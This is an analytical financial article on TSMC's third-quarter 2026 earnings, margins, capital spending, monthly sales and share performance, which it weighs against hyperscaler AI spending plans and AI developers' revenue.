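The exchange rate distorted the growth rates in the headlines. TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 50.9% from a year earlier in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars, because a US dollar was worth about 7% more in Taiwan's currency than in the third quarter of 2025. The US dollar figure better measures how much more TSMC's customers were buying.

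The July growth forecast had depended on a very strong end to the year, and by October it looked likely to be met. TSMC's revenue for the first nine months was $122.8 billion, already slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The company needed $48.5 billion in the fourth quarter to grow 40% for the year, and it was now forecasting about $53.3 billion. That would be 58% more than a year earlier, by far the fastest growth of any quarter in 2026.

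These results are a weaker test of the July doubts than they look. An advanced wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory, so customers had placed many of the third quarter's orders before the July sell-off. The guidance TSMC gave in October is more informative because it covers chips that customers were still ordering after several months of public worry about AI spending.

### Profit and margins

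TSMC's third-quarter net income was NT$763.06 billion, up 68.7% from a year earlier. That was 2.2% above the LSEG consensus of NT$746.3 billion reported by 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. In July, its ordinary business had beaten the forecast by about 2.5%.

Third-quarter profit rose 8% from the second quarter, while revenue rose 17.6%. Profit grew more slowly because the Vanguard gain had raised the second-quarter figure. Without the gain, second-quarter profit was about NT$648 billion, and the increase was 17.7%. Reported yearly profit growth fell from 77% in the second quarter to 69% in the third, but without the gain it rose from 63% to 69%.

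Analysts already knew the quarter's revenue because TSMC had published its September sales on 8 October, so the profit surprise came mostly from lower costs than they had assumed. Gross margin was 0.4 points above the midpoint of the July guidance. Operating margin was 1.7 points above its midpoint, and 黃 (2026) pointed out in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* that it was also above the top of the range. Research, sales and administration cost 7.7% of revenue, while the July guidance had implied about 9%.

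Gross margin fell short of the 67.5% that Morgan Stanley had expected and the nearly 70% that some fund managers had hoped for. But higher revenue made up for most of the difference:

- 66.4% of $46.72 billion = $31.0 billion, the gross profit TSMC made.
- 67.5% of $45.2 billion = $30.5 billion, Morgan Stanley's margin on the revenue TSMC had forecast.
- 70% of $45.2 billion = $31.6 billion, the most optimistic margin on the same revenue.

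TSMC made more gross profit than Morgan Stanley's margin forecast implied, and only 2% less than the most optimistic forecast implied. The third-quarter margin was therefore a poor reason to sell in July.

Gross margin still fell 1.3 points from the second quarter. TSMC blamed the early production of 2-nanometre chips, as Huang had warned in July. The node's share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8%, so its sales roughly tripled. TSMC forecast the same gross margin range of 65% to 67% for the fourth quarter, so it did not expect the node to lower the margin further as production grew. It will not be clear until 2027 whether the margin recovers, as it did for the 3-nanometre node.

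High-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue and grew 22% from the previous quarter. It supplied about four-fifths of TSMC's growth, compared with nearly all in the second quarter. Smartphone revenue rose 10% after two quarters of decline, but phone makers normally stock up in the autumn, so the rise is weak evidence that Wei was too gloomy about consumer products in July.

AlphaSense's summary of the results, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, could needlessly alarm readers because it reports a 12% drop in revenue from "DCE (Data Center Equipment)". In TSMC's accounts, DCE stands for digital consumer electronics, such as televisions and cameras, and makes up 1% of revenue.

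### Most of the extra spending was still to come

TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, but its spending fell from $15.7 billion in the second quarter to $13.84 billion in the third. That leaves between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion for the fourth quarter. Even the lower figure would be 40% more than it spent in the third quarter.

If TSMC spent only as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the second, the year's total would be $56.3 billion, about what it had indicated in April. So by the end of September, it had spent none of the increase that The Next Web blamed for the fall in its shares. It may still spend it, since large payments often fall due at the end of a year. But late deliveries of machines, which helped shrink the 2022 budget, could push some of the spending into 2027.

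The pause helped TSMC's cash. AlphaSense puts third-quarter capital spending at NT$443 billion, or 30% of revenue, down from 39% in the second quarter. TSMC also paid NT$156 billion in dividends, and its cash still rose by NT$488 billion. Together, these amounts suggest that operations brought in about NT$1,090 billion and that free cash flow was roughly NT$640 billion, more than twice the second quarter's. Both estimates would be too high if TSMC also borrowed or sold investments during the quarter. One quarter is weak evidence in either direction, because TSMC still has to pay for the machines it has ordered.

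TSMC's October results did not provide the details that Wei and Huang had left out in July. The company again said that its spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years, but gave no amount. Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026) described the company as cautious about 2027 because of economic pressures. In July Wei had cited an uncertain economy as a problem for consumer products, so the caution may not extend to AI chips. But TSMC's forecast of strong growth runs only to December.

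### Monthly sales up to October

TSMC's sales kept rising after the third quarter ended. The first two rows of the table come from TSMC's own list, and the others come from 黃's *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (2026) and the October results coverage.

| Month | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from previous month | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 467.6 | +5.6% | +44.7% |
| August | 514.8 | +10.1% | +53.3% |
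| September | 511.9 | −0.6% | +54.6% |
| October | 586.9 | +14.7% | +59.7% |

TSMC's monthly revenue hit a record in October, 14% above the previous high in August. Huang attributed this to Apple's orders for new iPhones as well as to AI chips, so not all of the increase reflects demand from data centres.

By 黃's calculation, October brought in about 34% of the revenue that TSMC had forecast for the quarter. October's share of fourth-quarter revenue in 2025 was similar, at about 35%. This suggests that TSMC was on course to meet its guidance, with no sign yet that it would greatly exceed it. To reach the top of the range, TSMC needed average monthly revenue of NT$570 billion in November and December, slightly less than its October revenue.

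The calculation uses TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026) converted the same sales to $17.81 billion, which implies a rate of almost NT$33. If that rate applied for the whole quarter, TSMC would need more New Taiwan dollars to reach its US dollar target, and October's share of the forecast would be 33.4%.

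Monthly sales don't show whether the chips are being used, because TSMC records the same revenue whether a processor goes into a working server or sits in a warehouse for lack of electricity. It was therefore as unclear in November as in July whether chips were piling up in storage.

### The shares from July to December

After the record fall of 17 July, the Taiex dropped another 4.65% on 28 July, its third-largest loss in points. Dealers quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers third steepest point drop amid AI spending concerns* (2026) blamed worries that the huge spending on AI might not produce comparable returns. Share prices had also fallen in South Korea and Japan that morning. Dealers' explanations are educated guesses, but TSMC had released no new results this time, so the second fall makes it more likely that fear about AI spending in general had caused much of the first.

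Investors approached TSMC's October results cautiously. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares rise as TSMC retreat limits gains* (2026) reported that some of them sold TSMC shares on 14 October to take profits. They already knew the quarter's revenue and had reason to expect a better forecast. Two days earlier, Multiplayer.it's *TSMC verso nuovi record, ma l'FMI avverte* had reported that Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to raise its growth forecast to the low or middle forties. TSMC forecast 44%, within that range, so the results contained few surprises to push the shares up. On 10 November, after the record October sales, the shares closed at NT$2,285, NT$5 below their price after the July crash.

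| Close | TSMC, Taipei | Change since 16 July | Taiex | Change since 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | NT$2,470 | – | 45,624.98 | – |
| 17 July | NT$2,290 | −7.3% | 42,671.27 | −6.5% |
| 27 November | NT$2,180 | −11.7% | 39,308.08 | −13.8% |
| 3 December | NT$2,315 | −6.3% | 42,043.09 | −7.9% |
| 4 December | NT$2,260 | −8.5% | 40,963.46 | −10.2% |

The late November prices come from 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電漲35元撐盤！台股收漲156點 櫃買跌1.4%賣壓重*, and those of 3 December from 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》台積電開低走高！終場上漲5元 台股上漲791點、資安股掀漲停潮* (2026). TSMC fell NT$55 the next day, according to 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電跌55元！台股開高殺低狂瀉1079點 資安股一枝獨秀*, even though American chip stocks had risen 3.9% overnight. The shares had gained 6% in the four sessions before that fall, so the size of the loss since July depends a good deal on which day is chosen.

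Someone who bought at NT$2,470 had lost 8.5% by 4 December, before dividends. If TSMC had merely met expectations, an investor who wanted 10% a year should have gained about 4% in that time. TSMC beat its own forecast and the shares still fell, so investors must have become less confident about its profits in later years or begun to demand a higher return for the risk.

Third-quarter earnings were NT$29.43 a share, or about NT$118 a year at that rate, so the shares traded at 19 times earnings. On 16 July they had traded at 25 times earnings, excluding the Vanguard gain from earnings. Earnings had risen by 18%, but the price-earnings ratio had fallen by almost a quarter, to close to its July 2025 level of 18.

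The growth that buyers were counting on fell too. With the same assumptions as for July, a 10% return and a sale after five years at 20 times earnings:

- NT$2,260 × 1.10⁵ = NT$3,640, the price the investor needs in five years.
- NT$3,640 ÷ 20 = NT$182, the yearly earnings per share that would support it.
- Growth from NT$118 to NT$182 in five years is 9.1% a year.

In July the same calculation gave 14.7%. An investor who still expected 14.7% growth could now hope for a return of about 16% a year. Investors who thought in July that the shares were fully priced had a good argument at NT$2,470, but a much weaker one at NT$2,260.

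TSMC lost less than the Taiex, so most of the decline was not specific to the company. The other companies in the index must have fallen by between 11% and 12% on average. This also counts against the idea that TSMC's spending plan was the lasting problem, because TSMC should then have done worse than companies with no such plan.

### What the hyperscalers planned to spend

The most direct threat to TSMC was that the cloud companies would cut their budgets, but they did not in 2026. The table compares the plans behind May's $725 billion total with those Fortune reported in October. The figures for Alphabet and Meta are again the top of each company's range.

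| Capital spending, 2026 | May | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $190 billion | $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $145 billion | $145 billion |
| Total | $725 billion | about $740 billion |

The change in how Microsoft classified some leases accounts for $15 billion of the $20 billion drop in its spending figure. Without that change, the four companies' plans rose by about $30 billion, or 4%. This is good for TSMC's orders in the next few quarters. But the increase is small compared with the 80% by which the October total exceeds the companies' 2025 spending, and TSMC's shareholders were depending on further growth in 2027 and beyond.

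The same four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

Comparing the $3 trillion with a yearly budget is misleading. Spread evenly, it would be $600 billion a year over five years or $100 billion a year over 30. Adding it to the $740 billion would count some spending twice, because a server that a company has agreed to buy becomes part of its capital spending on delivery. Much of the total will never reach a chip maker, since it will go to things like electricity and building leases.

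Still, such contracts make it harder for the hyperscalers to stop. A company that has leased a building for 20 years pays rent whether or not it installs any processors, so it has a reason to keep filling the building even when each new server earns less than it hoped. That supports TSMC's orders for a while, but could make the eventual cut more sudden. (The exit clauses that the BIS found in many leases would let some companies leave earlier.)

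### How they were paying for it

The later cash flow figures gave the sceptics more support. The Next Web wrote that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Amazon's had already turned negative in the year to June, so three of the four largest buyers were spending more than their businesses brought in.

Alphabet's cash from operations would have had to grow 18% from the year to March to cover its budgeted capital spending of $205 billion. After its share sale in June, it was in no danger of running out of money. But each year of negative free cash flow makes a company more dependent on lenders and shareholders, who can decide to stop funding it before a data centre is finished.

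This changes the July question about how long the spending could last. A hyperscaler with spare cash can keep buying chips for years if its managers believe in AI, but one that needs outside money must also persuade lenders or investors. TSMC's own cash was improving while its customers' was getting worse, the imbalance Covello had called unsustainable. It had lasted another quarter, but that doesn't prove Covello wrong.

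### What AI companies were earning

AI developers' sales were the best news for defenders of the spending. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026.

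Todd added up the figure himself, and neither company has published it. Given Anthropic's run rates in May and August, OpenAI would need to have been earning about $35 billion to $40 billion a year in July for the total to be right, which is plausible.

By the earlier break-even estimate, AI services need revenue of about $106 billion a year to recover what the four hyperscalers spent in 2025, and about $192 billion a year to recover the $740 billion now planned for 2026. Two companies together had almost reached $106 billion. Adding Microsoft's AI revenue would take the total well past that, though some revenue would be counted twice.

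Customers were adopting AI faster than most forecasters had predicted, which is further evidence against Kedrosky and colleagues' claim that the boom rests on borrowing instead of adoption. But borrowing was also growing, so the return remained uncertain.

Data centre owners also receive only part of an AI developer's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay researchers and other staff out of the $100 billion, and the break-even estimate did not allow for that. If they pay their computing bills with money from new investors, the cloud companies still get paid and TSMC still gets orders, but customers have not yet covered the cost.

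TSMC's record sales can't settle whether AI spending will earn a return, because they measure only what the hyperscalers and chip designers spend. No accounts published in 2026 could settle it either, because if servers last five years, one installed that autumn would have to keep earning until 2031.
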